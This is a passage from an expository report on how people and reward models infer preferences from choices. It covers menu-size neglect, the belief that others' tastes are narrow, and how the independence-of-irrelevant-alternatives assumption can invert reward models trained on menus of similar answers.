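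Participants' judgments also matched the model's in the other seven comparisons. The experiment was too small to show whether the differences in their ratings were of the predicted size.

To test how well rules of thumb could explain the students' rankings in Experiment 1, Jern and colleagues listed ten surface features of a choice, such as the number of rejected options and whether X was in all of them, and fitted a weight for each feature to the rankings. All ten features fitted the sweets rankings less well than the inverse model, which had no fitted weights, but two features were enough to fit the shock rankings better than it did. On choices left out of the fitting, the features had average correlations of 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model.

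The case for inverse reasoning is thus weaker for unpleasant options, and weaker still for individual students. In the shock condition, a single feature fitted 21 of the 39 students better than the inverse model did, although the best feature varied from student to student. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper on the same ranking task, Jern, Lucas and Kemp acknowledge that both accounts could be right. People might rely on surface features to reach the answers that Bayes' rule describes.

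Experiment 3 tested whether people expect others to always take the best option. Its 30 participants compared pairs of choices that would be equally strong evidence of a preference if people always took the best option. For example, someone who always does so and has picked X over A once will pick X every time, so seeing the choice again adds no evidence. Participants nevertheless judged that repeated choices showed a stronger liking for X, and in all eight comparisons their judgments went in the direction the logit model predicted. They apparently allowed for whims or for reasons they could not see.

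### What the rankings leave untested

In all of these experiments, participants answered questions about X. They never estimated how much the person would enjoy the sweets left behind, which is the estimate needed to distinguish a broad prior from a narrow or exclusive one.

The rankings also contain little information about the observer's prior. Jern and colleagues varied the prior mean for sweets from 0.5 to 24 and the standard deviation from 0.25 to 16, and the model's fit hardly changed. This strengthens the support for inverse reasoning, because the fit does not depend on one particular choice of prior. But observers with very different expectations about how much people like sweets would also sort the cards in nearly the same order. In the lake and city example, by contrast, the prior mean often determined whether the rejected city counted as disliked.

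The model's prior treats the sweets as independent, and a prior that links them could fit some of the rankings equally well. Suppose the rewards of all the sweets have mean m and variance 1, every pair has the same correlation ρ, and the person always takes the best. The expected reward of a sweet chosen from n single sweets is then

m + e(n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here e(n) is the average of the highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor √(1 − ρ) is the same for every menu, so ρ does not affect the order of the four single-sweet menus in the table. An observer who expects someone with a sweet tooth to like all five sweets would sort those cards in the same order as an observer who treats the five tastes as unrelated. Choices between bags of different sizes depend on ρ in more complicated ways, and Jern and colleagues did not test other correlations.

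Adding up the rewards of separate items is another simplification, because an item's value can depend on what comes with it. A Blu-ray disc is worth little without a player, and ice cream with tomatoes is worse than either alone. Jern and colleagues cite an experiment by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010) in which people took some such interactions into account when inferring preferences, but still consider the question largely open.

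### How much a larger menu should matter

The quantity e(n) also shows how menu size affects what a choice reveals. The figures below assume independent standard normal rewards and a person who always takes the best option. An average option has a reward of zero.

| Options on the menu | Expected reward of the chosen option | Expected reward of each rejected option | Chance that a rejected option is better than average |
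|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.42 | 31% |
| 6 | 1.27 | −0.25 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.17 | 44% |

The best of six dishes is usually better than the best of two, so an observer should infer a stronger liking for the chosen dish when the menu was longer. A longer menu also makes each rejection weaker evidence of dislike. The dish rejected from a menu of two is the worse of the pair, but the five rejected from a menu of six include the person's second favorite, and on average the person likes two of the five more than an average dish.

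The difference of 0.70 between the best of six and the best of two is the most this independent model allows. Random error in the person's choices and positive correlation among the rewards both reduce it. At ρ = 0.8, the difference falls to 0.31, because a person who likes one dish on the menu then tends to like them all and has less to gain from a wider selection.

### Overlooking the size of the menu

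People tend to respond much more to the number of options when they are choosing than when they are observing someone else's choice. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments with 10,092 adults in the United States, in which observers consistently underestimated how much the number of options affects a person's liking for what they chose.

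In a video from Chicago Booth, the business school where Hu works, she and the narrator describe the first experiment, the template for the others. Participants read about ordering a side dish in a restaurant. The researchers randomly assigned them either to choose a dish or to observe someone else's choice, and to a menu of either two or six dishes. Choosers then rated how much they liked their dish, and observers predicted how much the other person would like theirs.

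Choosers reported liking their dish more when they had picked it from six options rather than two, but observers' predictions depended much less on the size of the menu. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), an article from VanEpps's university, reports that observers treated choices from two and six options much the same.

Hu and her co-authors attribute the error to inattention. People recognise that the number of options matters, but they usually don't consider it when they think about someone else's choice. The experiments support this explanation, because the error shrank when the researchers drew attention to the menu by having participants consider menus of several sizes at once, describing the decision as ranking the options instead of choosing one, or having participants recall the number of options before making their prediction.

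This also explains why the students with the 47 cards did so well. They clearly took the menu into account, since their average rank for a choice of X rose from 30.5 to 42.3 as the number of single sweets on offer went from two to five. But they had all the menus in front of them, which is one of the conditions that reduced the neglect. Outside the laboratory, people mostly see one choice at a time, so the model's close fit to the students' rankings probably overstates how well people interpret choices in daily life.

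An observer who overlooks which options were available will tend to overestimate how much the chooser liked the chosen option when there were few. Hu gives the example of a vote in a two-party system, which may express dislike of the other candidate more than support for the chosen one. She suggests that people who read such votes as enthusiasm may overestimate how much others differ from them, which could make compromise harder. That is plausible, but it requires the observer to form a view of how the voter feels about the rejected candidate, as well as to overestimate support for the chosen one.

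A larger menu may do more than offer a better match, which complicates using choosers' own ratings as the standard. *Choice Set Size Shapes Self-Expression* reports six studies, with 3,549 participants in total, in which people who chose from larger assortments felt that their choices expressed more about themselves, whether or not the larger assortment had helped them satisfy their preferences. If this feeling also raises people's ratings of what they chose, then observers are missing both this effect of menu size and the statistical effect in the table above.

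### Sets that reflect the person's own tastes

A restaurant decides how many dishes to put on its menu, so the number isn't evidence of the diner's tastes. But the size of a consideration set depends on the person, because the set contains the options that they like well enough to consider choosing.

According to *Who Likes It More?*, people infer that someone with a small consideration set likes each option in it more than someone with a large set does. Marketing professionals made the same inference. But people also inferred that the person with the larger set liked the category as a whole more.

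Whether the inference about single options is correct depends on why the set is small. Suppose a diner's rewards for restaurants follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the diner considers every restaurant whose reward is above a threshold. A diner with a mean of 0 and a threshold of 0 considers half of all restaurants, and their average reward is 0.80. Another diner with the same mean but a threshold of 1 considers only 16 percent of restaurants, and their average reward is 1.53, so the observers' inference would be right about this diner.

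A third diner might also consider only 16 percent of restaurants, but because their mean reward across all restaurants is lower, at −1, while the threshold is still 0. The average reward in that diner's set is 0.53, less than in the large set. The fussy diner and this unenthusiastic one have sets of the same size, so an observer who infers strong liking from a small set has assumed that the diner is fussy. That assumption is related to the belief that other people's tastes are narrow, but it concerns how much people like the few things they accept.

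### Learners that assume the wrong menu

Methods that learn rewards from people can also use the wrong set of options. When a person demonstrates a task to a robot or corrects its movement, the learning method treats the action as a choice from everything the person could have done. The designer has to specify that set, and it may differ from the options the person had or considered.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) classify the ways the options a robot assumes a person had can differ from the options the person actually had, and compare the consequences. They find that some kinds of error neither help nor harm on average, but others are extremely harmful and can lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

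The holiday example shows how the damage can vary so much. Suppose a traveller repeatedly chooses among a lake, a city and the mountains, but the observer believes that only the lake and the city were available and discards any mountain bookings as recording errors. Under the logit model, the odds of choosing the lake over the city do not depend on which other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can fail when some options are near-duplicates. As long as it holds, the remaining bookings still give the right difference in reward between the lake and the city, although the observer learns nothing about the mountains.

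Assuming that an unavailable option was available is a much worse error. Suppose a traveller gives the city a reward of 2, the lake 1 and a campsite 0, but every city hotel is full. The traveller makes ten trips, all to the lake or the campsite. An observer who thinks the city was available each time would expect someone with these rewards to book it on about two-thirds of trips. The chance of ten trips with no city booking would be less than 1 in 50,000, so the observer almost rules out the true rewards and concludes that the traveller likes the city least. More trips like these would make the observer more certain of this wrong conclusion.

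Misjudging the size of the menu is a less serious error when the observer knows which options were actually available. Someone who treats the best of two dishes as the best of six will overestimate how much the diner likes it, by up to 0.70 in the independent model, but will still be right that the diner probably prefers it to the other dish.

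## The belief that other people's tastes are narrow

Unlike Jern and colleagues, Barasz, Kim and John asked people to judge the options that someone had not chosen. Their paper *The Role of (Dis)similarity in (Mis)predicting Others' Preferences* reports five studies in which participants sensibly expected another person to like things similar to what that person had chosen, but wrongly expected them to dislike different things.

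### From a lake holiday to a dislike of cities

In one of the studies, participants predicted whether a man called Joe would like or dislike a holiday in a city or in the mountains. One group knew nothing about his past holidays, while the other knew he had once gone to a lake. According to an article from Darden, Kim's business school at the University of Virginia, 9.8 percent of the group that knew nothing predicted that Joe disliked cities, compared with 33 percent of the group that knew about the lake. Participants who knew about the lake expected him to like the mountains.

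The share predicting dislike more than tripled, but two-thirds of the people who knew about the lake still did not predict it. The belief that tastes are narrow is therefore common but not universal. The percentages also do not show how strongly participants held it, because someone who thought dislike slightly more likely than not would give the same answer as someone who was certain.

Few participants expected Joe to dislike cities before they heard about the lake, which helps to rule out the explanation that they expected people to be lukewarm about everything. An observer with that expectation would tend to think that a rejected option is disliked, whatever they assume about how tastes fit together. Luo, Jung and Spiller (2024), in *It Takes Much More to Understand Me Than to Understand You*, also note earlier findings that people tend to think others like goods more than they do themselves.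 Participants came to think Joe disliked cities because of what they heard about the lake.

People have stereotypes about holidaymakers, such as the outdoor type who can't stand crowds. The answers about Joe could therefore come from an exclusive prior about lakes and cities or from a narrow prior about tastes in general. Using invented objects would help to separate the two, because nobody starts with the belief that liking one unfamiliar object rules out liking another. If observers still inferred that someone disliked an object that looked unlike the chosen one, that would favour a narrow prior.

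Barasz, Kim and John conclude that people believe others have a narrow and homogeneous range of preferences. In their account, an observer treats the first known choice as the centre of someone's tastes and expects the person to like other options less the more they differ from it. The observer then sees a very different option as "actively rejected and disliked", rather than as one the person may have no strong feelings about.

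### Predictions compared with real choices

If Joe is an invented character, there is no fact about whether he dislikes cities. The holiday study shows what people infer, but showing that they infer too much requires evidence about what real people like or choose.

In an experiment on film choices, participants choosing for themselves could switch to either a similar film with a worse star rating or a dissimilar film with a better one. Nearly seven in ten chose the better-rated, dissimilar film. Barasz, Kim and John report that people fail to predict this choice for others.

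Offering a bonus for accurate predictions did not remove the error. If 70 percent of people switch to the better film, always predicting the switch is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for always predicting the similar film, so participants had a financial reason to predict the switch more often. Kim interprets their failure to do so as a sign that people feel very confident about the inference. A bonus can make people think harder, but it gives them no new information about other people's tastes.

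The film experiment shows that people mispredict others' choices, but it does not quite show that they wrongly infer dislike. Someone who chooses a highly rated documentary over a poorly rated thriller prefers the documentary, but may like both films or neither. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with an exclusive prior. If liking thrillers ruled out liking documentaries, the high rating would have led most thriller lovers to choose a film they disliked.

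Observers could also make this error because they underestimate how much other people care about star ratings. In a simple version of the logit model, the reward for switching is the gain from better quality minus the loss from a poorer match with the person's tastes. A 70 percent chance of switching corresponds to a net gain of about 0.85. Observers would predict too few switches if they overestimated that loss, as the narrow-taste account holds, or if they underestimated the gain. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking observers to predict choices between two films of the same genre with different ratings. If those predictions were accurate, the error would have to come from observers' beliefs about genre.

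Darden's article applies the film result to online groceries and medicine. Online grocers often replace an out-of-stock item with the most similar one available, even if its quality is lower, and Kim's finding suggests that many customers would rather spend the money on something else. That is a reasonable guess, but a shopper who needs flour for a cake is less free to switch than someone choosing a film. Kim's medical example is more serious. A physician whose terminally ill patient once chose an aggressive treatment might assume that the patient rejects palliative care, and so never discuss it properly.

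### Whether the inference could be rational

Some tastes exclude others. A person who always orders the vegan dish probably won't enjoy a steak, and an observer who has met many such people has good reason to connect choosing one thing with disliking another. Barasz, Kim and John used pairs such as lakes and cities, or documentaries and thrillers, where many people enjoy both. Connecting choice with dislike could fail on these pairs even if it works for most pairs in daily life.

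Opposed tastes are not even necessary for a rejection to be evidence of dislike. A traveller who could have gone to a city and went to a lake instead is more likely than average to dislike cities, even if the two tastes are unrelated. But Bayes' rule limits how far this inference can go:

P(dislikes cities | chose the lake) ≤ P(dislikes cities) / P(chose the lake)

The limit exists because the lake can attract, at most, everyone who dislikes cities. Suppose 9.8 percent of travellers really dislike cities, and half of all travellers choose the lake when offered the lake or a city. Even if everyone who dislikes cities chooses the lake, they make up only 19.6 percent of those who choose it.

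A negative correlation between the two tastes barely changes the share of lake-choosers who dislike cities. If rewards follow the normal model of the earlier section and travellers always take the better option, that share is 19 percent when the tastes are unrelated and 19.6 percent when they are perfectly opposed. It is 14 percent at a correlation of 0.8, and it stays below 33 percent at every correlation.

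The defence is stronger if Joe chose from a wider range of holidays, so that fewer travellers chose a lake. Suppose only 20 percent did. The 33 percent figure would then be correct if 67 percent of people who dislike cities and 15 percent of everyone else chose a lake. People who dislike cities would be about 4.5 times as likely as others to choose one. That could be true, and a survey of travellers could check it.

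These calculations treat 9.8 and 33 percent as probabilities, but they are the shares of participants who gave a particular answer. If each participant gave whichever answer seemed more likely, the standard is stricter, because predicting dislike would be right only if more than half of lake-goers disliked cities. With a starting figure of 9.8 percent, people who dislike cities would have to be more than nine times as likely as others to choose a lake, which is possible only if fewer than a fifth of all travellers choose one.

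In a fair test of the defence, a large group of people would rate many options and then choose from known menus. A second group would estimate, for each option, what percentage of the people who chose it dislike each of the others. The pairs of options would have to be a random sample of things people encounter in daily life, since the defence is that the 2016 studies used unrepresentative pairs. If the estimates matched the true percentages on average, inferring dislike from dissimilarity would be sound as a general rule, even though it fails with films. If the estimates were too high for most kinds of pair, the defence would fail.

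Researchers could also test whether an observer's beliefs are consistent without knowing anyone's true tastes. The probability the observer gives to Joe disliking cities, before learning his choice, must equal the average of the probabilities they would give after each possible choice, weighted by how likely they think each choice is. Suppose an observer starts at 9.8 percent and would move to 33 percent on learning that Joe had visited a lake, a mountain or a beach. If the observer also thinks that these make up half of all holidays, the average is at least 16.5 percent, so their beliefs are inconsistent, even if lake lovers do tend to dislike cities.

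Another defence is that some mistakes are worse than others. A host may feel more regret after serving a dish the guest hates than after missing the chance to serve one they would have loved. This can justify a safe menu, but not a false belief about what the guest likes. It also does not explain the film predictions, where participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

### Other evidence on how people read choices

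Research on children suggests that people learn early to infer preferences from behaviour. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites work by Repacholi and Gopnik showing that children recognise by about 18 months that other people can have preferences different from their own. Preschool children can also use statistical evidence. If someone keeps taking a kind of toy that is rare in the box, children infer that the person prefers it, because the choices are unlikely to be random.

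These findings are compatible with those of Barasz, Kim and John. Both children and adults seem to have an adequate model of how people choose, which they need to infer what someone likes from a pattern of choices. Inferring what else that person likes also requires a belief about which tastes go together, and this belief can be mistaken even in people who are good at the first task.

Orhun and Urminsky offer a different account of how people interpret someone else's choice. They find that people project the relationship between their own evaluations and their own decision onto others. For example, someone who chose a lake but nearly went to a city might assume that another lake-goer also found the decision close, while someone who chose a lake because they hate cities might assume that the other person hates them too.

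Projection probably contributes to many individual judgments, but it does not by itself explain the film results. If observers had assumed that others would choose as they themselves would, nearly seven in ten would have predicted the switch to the better film, but observers failed to predict it. A belief that others have narrower tastes than one's own explains why the error goes in this direction.

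### Mistaking an extreme feature for the motive

Observers also make assumptions about why someone chose an option. Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019), in *I know why you voted for Trump*, argue that the more extreme a feature of the chosen option is, the more important observers think it was to the chooser. They call this the value-weight heuristic, because observers use the value of a feature to judge how much weight the chooser gave it. In seven studies with more than 2,000 participants, they found it in political choices, product choices and decisions to move to another city.

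IESE Insight's *Are We Perceiving More Polarization Than There Actually Is?* describes the first two studies. Five days after the 2016 US presidential election, 300 Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump voters explained their own votes and said how they thought others had decided. Clinton voters tended to think Trump's immigration policy had been important to his supporters. Trump voters reported giving more weight to his economic policies, which were less extreme. Clinton voters who thought immigration had mattered more to Trump voters also viewed those voters less favourably.

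In the second study, which did not involve politics, more than 200 participants rated the climate of Fort Lauderdale in Florida and Fort Worth in Texas, and judged how important the weather had been to a hypothetical person who moved there. Those who thought the weather more extreme also thought it had mattered more to the decision. Esade, the Spanish business school where Barasz and Evangelidis later worked, reports that this remained true after the researchers controlled for which city the person had moved to. Participants' judgments of importance therefore depended on their view of the weather as well as on the weather itself.

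Barasz and her co-authors attribute the effect to observers' belief that an extreme feature is more informative about the chooser's preferences, which leads them to judge the feature more important.

Observers are right to think so, up to a point. Suppose the chosen option scores Δ higher than the alternative on some feature, and the difference in reward is wΔ + e. Here w is the weight the person gives the feature, with variance 1 across people, and e is everything else that matters and is standard normal. If the person takes the option with the higher reward, the choice raises the observer's estimate of w by the amounts below.

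| Advantage on the feature, Δ | Rise in expected weight if people disagree about the feature (average weight 0) | Rise in expected weight if most people like the feature (average weight 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

People disagree about hard lines on immigration, so the harder a candidate's line, the more a vote for that candidate suggests that the voter approves of it, although the rise can never exceed 0.80 in this model. Most people like good weather, so the better a city's weather, the less a move there shows about how much the person cares about weather, because people with ordinary tastes would also find it attractive.

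The answers about Florida may still have been correct. Participants judged how important the weather had been to the decision. In the model, the weather contributes w × Δ, which increases with Δ even for someone with an average love of sunshine. It would be a mistake to treat that contribution as evidence of an unusual w, but the weather study does not show that participants did this.

Trump voters' own explanations provide a standard for judging the observers in the election study. That standard is imperfect, since voters may play down a motive that others condemn, or may not know exactly why they voted as they did. But the observers' reasoning also had a weakness that does not depend on self-reports. Even if many people who wanted a border wall voted for Trump, it does not follow that most Trump voters chose him because they wanted a wall, and some may have voted for him despite the proposal.

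Barasz says in an interview for *Clinton voters inaccurately fixate on Trump's extreme positions* (Dolan, 2018) that some people really are motivated by extreme features, and that her team has no data on how often observers are wrong to infer this motive. The studies show that people are prone to infer too much from an extreme feature, but provide no error rate that an observer could use to correct the inference.

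### Ways to correct the belief

Kim's most direct proposed remedy is for observers to think about how varied their own tastes are before judging someone else's. When she had participants do this, the error in their predictions for others shrank. This supports the explanation that the error comes from believing other people's tastes are narrow, since thinking about broad tastes should then reduce it. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

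The remedy replaces an assumption about other people with a fact about the observer, so it works only to the extent that the observer is typical. Someone who enjoys both opera and wrestling will become more willing to believe that others have broad tastes, but an observer who spends every holiday at the same lake may become more confident that Joe dislikes cities.

Kim also advises observers to imagine a hundred people who enjoyed a lake holiday and to estimate how many of them would dislike a night in the city. Darden's article gives no test results for this advice. The rationale is sensible, because observers have to estimate a proportion instead of giving a single verdict on one man. An observer who thinks of Joe as the outdoor type may find it harder to believe the same of all hundred people.

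Neglect of menu size seems easier to correct, since Misbach reports that it shrinks when something draws attention to the menu. Drawing attention to someone's choice would not help in the same way if the observer's belief about tastes is wrong. Paying people to concentrate on their predictions did not correct the error, but reminding them how broad their own tastes are reduced it.

A later review by Barasz and Kim covers how people misread others' choices more generally. Esade's *How we make sense (and nonsense) of other's decisions* summarises the review and suggests that people whose decisions affect others should rely less on passive observation and more on simple conversation. For example, someone can ask Joe whether he likes cities, and a physician can ask a patient about palliative care.

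People may not see the need to ask others about their preferences. In four preregistered studies with 2,219 participants, Luo and colleagues found that people often consider others' statements of preference more informative than their own. In one design, some participants stated a preference and rated how much it would tell others about them, while other participants rated how much a randomly chosen statement from someone else revealed about that person. In another, participants estimated the minimum number of facts that someone would need to predict their preferences accurately, or that they would need to predict someone else's. They thought that predicting another person's preferences would take fewer facts.

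Participants also thought that a specific preference, such as liking fusion jazz, revealed more about another person than a general one, such as liking jazz, but they saw no such difference in statements about themselves. This fits with a belief that other people's tastes are narrow, because knowing one of a person's narrow tastes reveals much about the rest. The studies measured how informative people thought the statements were, so they do not show whether people underestimate what others can learn about them or overestimate what they can learn about others.

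## Assumptions about preference structure inside reward models

People who guess at someone's tastes have beliefs about which preferences go together, even if they never state them. Developers who fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula also make an assumption about how preferences are related, usually without writing it down. The formula treats how much a person likes one option as unrelated to how much they like another, and the network that produces the scores introduces further assumptions about which answers are similar.

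### Red buses and blue buses

The independence of irrelevant alternatives, by which a third option leaves the odds between two others unchanged, follows directly from the logit formula. For any menu M that contains both i and j,

P(i | r, M) / P(j | r, M) = exp(r(i)) / exp(r(j)) = exp(r(i) − r(j))

Both probabilities have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels.

The classic counterexample comes from Debreu (1960). *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which half of all commuters prefer red buses and half prefer blue ones. At first, they choose between company A's red bus and a blue bus. Company B then starts running an identical red bus. Commuters who prefer red don't care which company they travel with, so they split evenly between the two red buses, while those who prefer blue keep taking the blue bus.

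| Bus | Share before company B arrives | Actual share afterwards | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, company A | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Red, company B | – | 25% | 33% |
| Blue | 50% | 50% | 33% |

The logit model has to keep the odds between company A's bus and the blue bus at 1 to 1. The two red buses are equally attractive, so each of the three buses gets a third of the commuters. The model therefore predicts that a third of the blue bus's riders will switch to a colour they like less, just because there is now a second red bus. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite Benson and colleagues (2016), who show that many real data sets also violate the property.

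### What independent random terms assume

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) interprets the Gumbel disturbances behind the logit formula as differences between people. In its example, a language model recommends recipes. Each recipe has a base reward that is the same for everyone, plus a disturbance for each person that reflects their taste.

On this interpretation, treating the disturbances as independent is an assumption about preference structure. It implies that someone who likes company A's red bus more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to like company B's. This is false when the buses are identical, which is why the prediction fails.

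Independence also limits what an observer can learn from a choice. Suppose a lake, a city and a lakeside cabin have equal base rewards, and a traveller picks the lake over the city. Under the logit model, the lake's expected reward rises by ln 2, or 0.69, and the city's falls by the same amount. (The standard deviation of a disturbance is 1.28.) The cabin's expected reward does not change, because the choice depended only on the disturbances for the lake and the city, which are independent of the cabin's. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that, under this model, a person's earlier choices do not change the average reward of an option the person has not yet faced.

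This assumption is neither narrow, which would raise the estimate for the cabin, nor exclusive, which would lower the estimate for the city further.

A standard reward model keeps only the base reward r(x, a), with no term for individual tastes, so an answer to a given prompt has the same score for every user. Even if a user always picks the shorter of two answers, the score of the next long answer shown to that user doesn't change.

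### Letting tastes go together

The correlated probit model drops the independence assumption. It gives the rewards of all the options a joint normal distribution across people, with a mean and variance for each option and a covariance for each pair. This extends the graded-reward example from earlier in the report to any number of options. The extra flexibility requires many more parameters, 65 for ten options compared with 10 in the logit model.

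The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / s(i, j))

Here μ(i) is the mean reward of option i, s(i, j) is the standard deviation across people of the difference between the rewards of i and j, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For fixed variances, s(i, j) falls as the correlation between the two rewards rises.

If all the means are zero, the fraction is zero for every pair. Since Φ(0) is one half, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever the correlations are. Suppose the rewards for the lake, the cabin and the city all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the city's reward is uncorrelated with the other two. The table shows the effect of changing the correlation between the lake and cabin rewards.

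| Correlation between lake and cabin | Split in any pair | Share choosing the city from all three | Share choosing the lake (same for the cabin) | Change in the cabin's expected reward after someone picks the lake over the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 50/50 | 26.6% | 36.7% | −0.45 |
| 0 | 50/50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 50/50 | 42.8% | 28.6% | +0.45 |

Three analysts who each assumed a different row would all fit any number of pairwise comparisons perfectly, but they would disagree about whether someone who picked the lake is more or less likely than average to enjoy the cabin. Choices among all three options distinguish between the rows. As the correlation approaches 1, the shares approach those in the bus example, with 50 percent for the city and 25 percent each for the lake and the cabin.

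The problem remains when the means are unequal. Three options give three pairwise probabilities but four unknowns: two differences between means and three standard deviations, one for each pair, minus one because the unit of reward is arbitrary. Ten options give 45 probabilities and 53 unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities, even after the zero point and unit are fixed.

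They also prove that choices of the best of three options, combined with the pairwise choices, are enough to determine the means and covariances under the same conventions. The argument starts by recovering complete rankings:

P(i, then j, then k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three)

People who prefer j to k hold one of three rankings: i-j-k, j-i-k or j-k-i. Removing those who put j first leaves only i-j-k. Repeating this for the other orders gives the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings. Only the differences between rewards affect a ranking, so each person can be represented as a point on a plane, which the six rankings divide into six slices. The proof shows that only one normal distribution, apart from its overall scale, puts the right share of people in every slice. The result extends to more options by combining the results for overlapping groups of three.

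### How much the correlations improve predictions

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the models on six options for which they knew a person's preferences. They gave each model the person's ranking of four options and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the median accuracy for some of the data sets. The film data sets include only films with at least the stated number of ratings.

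| Data | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, equal means, covariances of plus or minus one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Artificial, equal means, random covariances | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Artificial, random means, random covariances | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Sushi, with everyone ranking every item | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
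| Netflix, 150,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| MovieLens, 50,000 ratings | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The results on artificial data with equal means match the theory. Because no option is more popular than any other, the logit model predicts choices no better than chance, and neither does the probit model trained on pairs.

Modelling correlations has much weaker support in the real data. Training on best-of-three choices improved accuracy over the logit model by two percentage points for sushi and not at all for the jokes or the two film data sets in the table. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement modest and attribute this to large differences in average popularity, which the logit model already captures.

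On the real data, the probit model trained on pairs did worse than the simpler logit model, by as much as five points. The artificial data suggest why. When tastes were unrelated, the model trained on pairs found correlations that did not exist. When tastes were related, its results could depend on the starting values used in training, which then acted as an unintended prior. Dropping the independence assumption therefore helps only if the data contain enough information to estimate how tastes are related.

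Correlations may matter more when someone has to choose a set of options. The researchers used each model to find the two kinds of sushi that would serve people best if everyone could choose between them. The logit model's best pair was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, both popular. The probit model trained on best-of-three choices had sea urchin in place of fatty tuna. People differ widely about sea urchin, and those who like it tend to be less keen on tuna. More people in the test group had their favourite sushi on the menu when it included sea urchin.

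### What the correlations still do not show

The impossibility result applies when each comparison comes from a separate, unknown person. Pairwise comparisons can reveal correlations if the analyst knows which ones came from the same person and that person's tastes are stable. In the zero-mean example, the analyst could ask every traveller to compare the lake with the city and then the cabin with the city. Travellers would split 50/50 on each question, but the share who preferred both the lake and the cabin to the city would be 42.8 percent if the lake–cabin correlation were 0.8, and 33.3 percent if it were 0.

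Matrix completion, a method that estimates ratings for each known user, reached an accuracy of 0.78 on one artificial data set, almost the same as the best probit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that matrix completion needs many observations per user. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether people disagree because their tastes differ in lasting ways or because the format forced those with no clear preference to pick a side.

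Like pairwise choices, best-of-three choices do not determine the zero point of a person's rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward would not change even a complete ranking of a hundred destinations, so the ranking cannot distinguish someone who likes both of two destinations from someone who likes neither.

The missing component also affects how to read the correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fix the zero point by making each person's rewards sum to zero, so the model describes how much someone likes an option relative to the other options in the data. If three rewards are independent with equal variances, subtracting each person's average gives every pair a correlation of −0.5. With hundreds of films this effect is tiny, but the correlations still describe rewards measured relative to each person's average.

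The Netflix model, for example, gives *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* a correlation of −0.41, and *Spider-Man* and its sequel a correlation of 0.56. The negative correlation means that people who rate *Memento* highly compared with other films tend to rate *Pearl Harbor* relatively low. It is not evidence that they dislike *Pearl Harbor*, because someone who loves films may enjoy both. Even a strong negative correlation therefore does not justify an exclusive prior.

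### When similar answers split the vote

The bus problem can make a reward model give higher rewards to the wrong answers. Suppose 60 percent of labellers prefer informative answers, 40 percent prefer concise ones, and none care which of several similar answers they pick. If every menu holds one answer of each kind, labellers choose the informative answer 60 percent of the time. Its fitted reward is then higher than the concise answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

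Xu and colleagues consider menus with two informative answers and one concise answer. The 60 percent of labellers who prefer informative answers split evenly between the two, so each is chosen 30 percent of the time, while the concise answer is chosen 40 percent of the time. A logit reward model reproduces these shares by giving the concise answer a reward higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards concise answers, which most labellers like less.

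They demonstrated the effect with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and answers from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, while GPT-4 added details about Oppenheimer's life. GPT-4 also acted as the labellers. In 70 percent of cases they told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more, and in the rest as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked GPT-4's answers about 70 percent of the time, regardless of how many answers it had to choose from.

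The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and another on 800 menus, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. They then tested both on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the simulated labeller's choice about 70 percent of the time and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. The model trained on menus of four predicted the choice correctly less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

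This reversal follows from arithmetic. Each of the three GPT-4 answers wins about 23 percent of the time, while the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30 percent. A logit model that matches these shares predicts that the GPT-3.5 answer would beat a GPT-4 answer 56 percent of the time, although the true figure is 30 percent. GPT-4's answers would have received the higher reward only if more than 75 percent of the labellers had preferred them. In general, one kind of answer gets the higher reward only if its share of the labellers' choices exceeds its share of the menu.

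This rule also explains why pairs are safer. If a pair holds one answer of each kind, each kind has half the places, so the kind most labellers prefer gets the higher reward. Xu and colleagues accordingly say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the most common method, which learns from pairwise comparisons. Their experiment suggests that it is risky to change the format of the data without changing the model. They used simulated labellers and report results for only one question, though they say other questions gave similar results.

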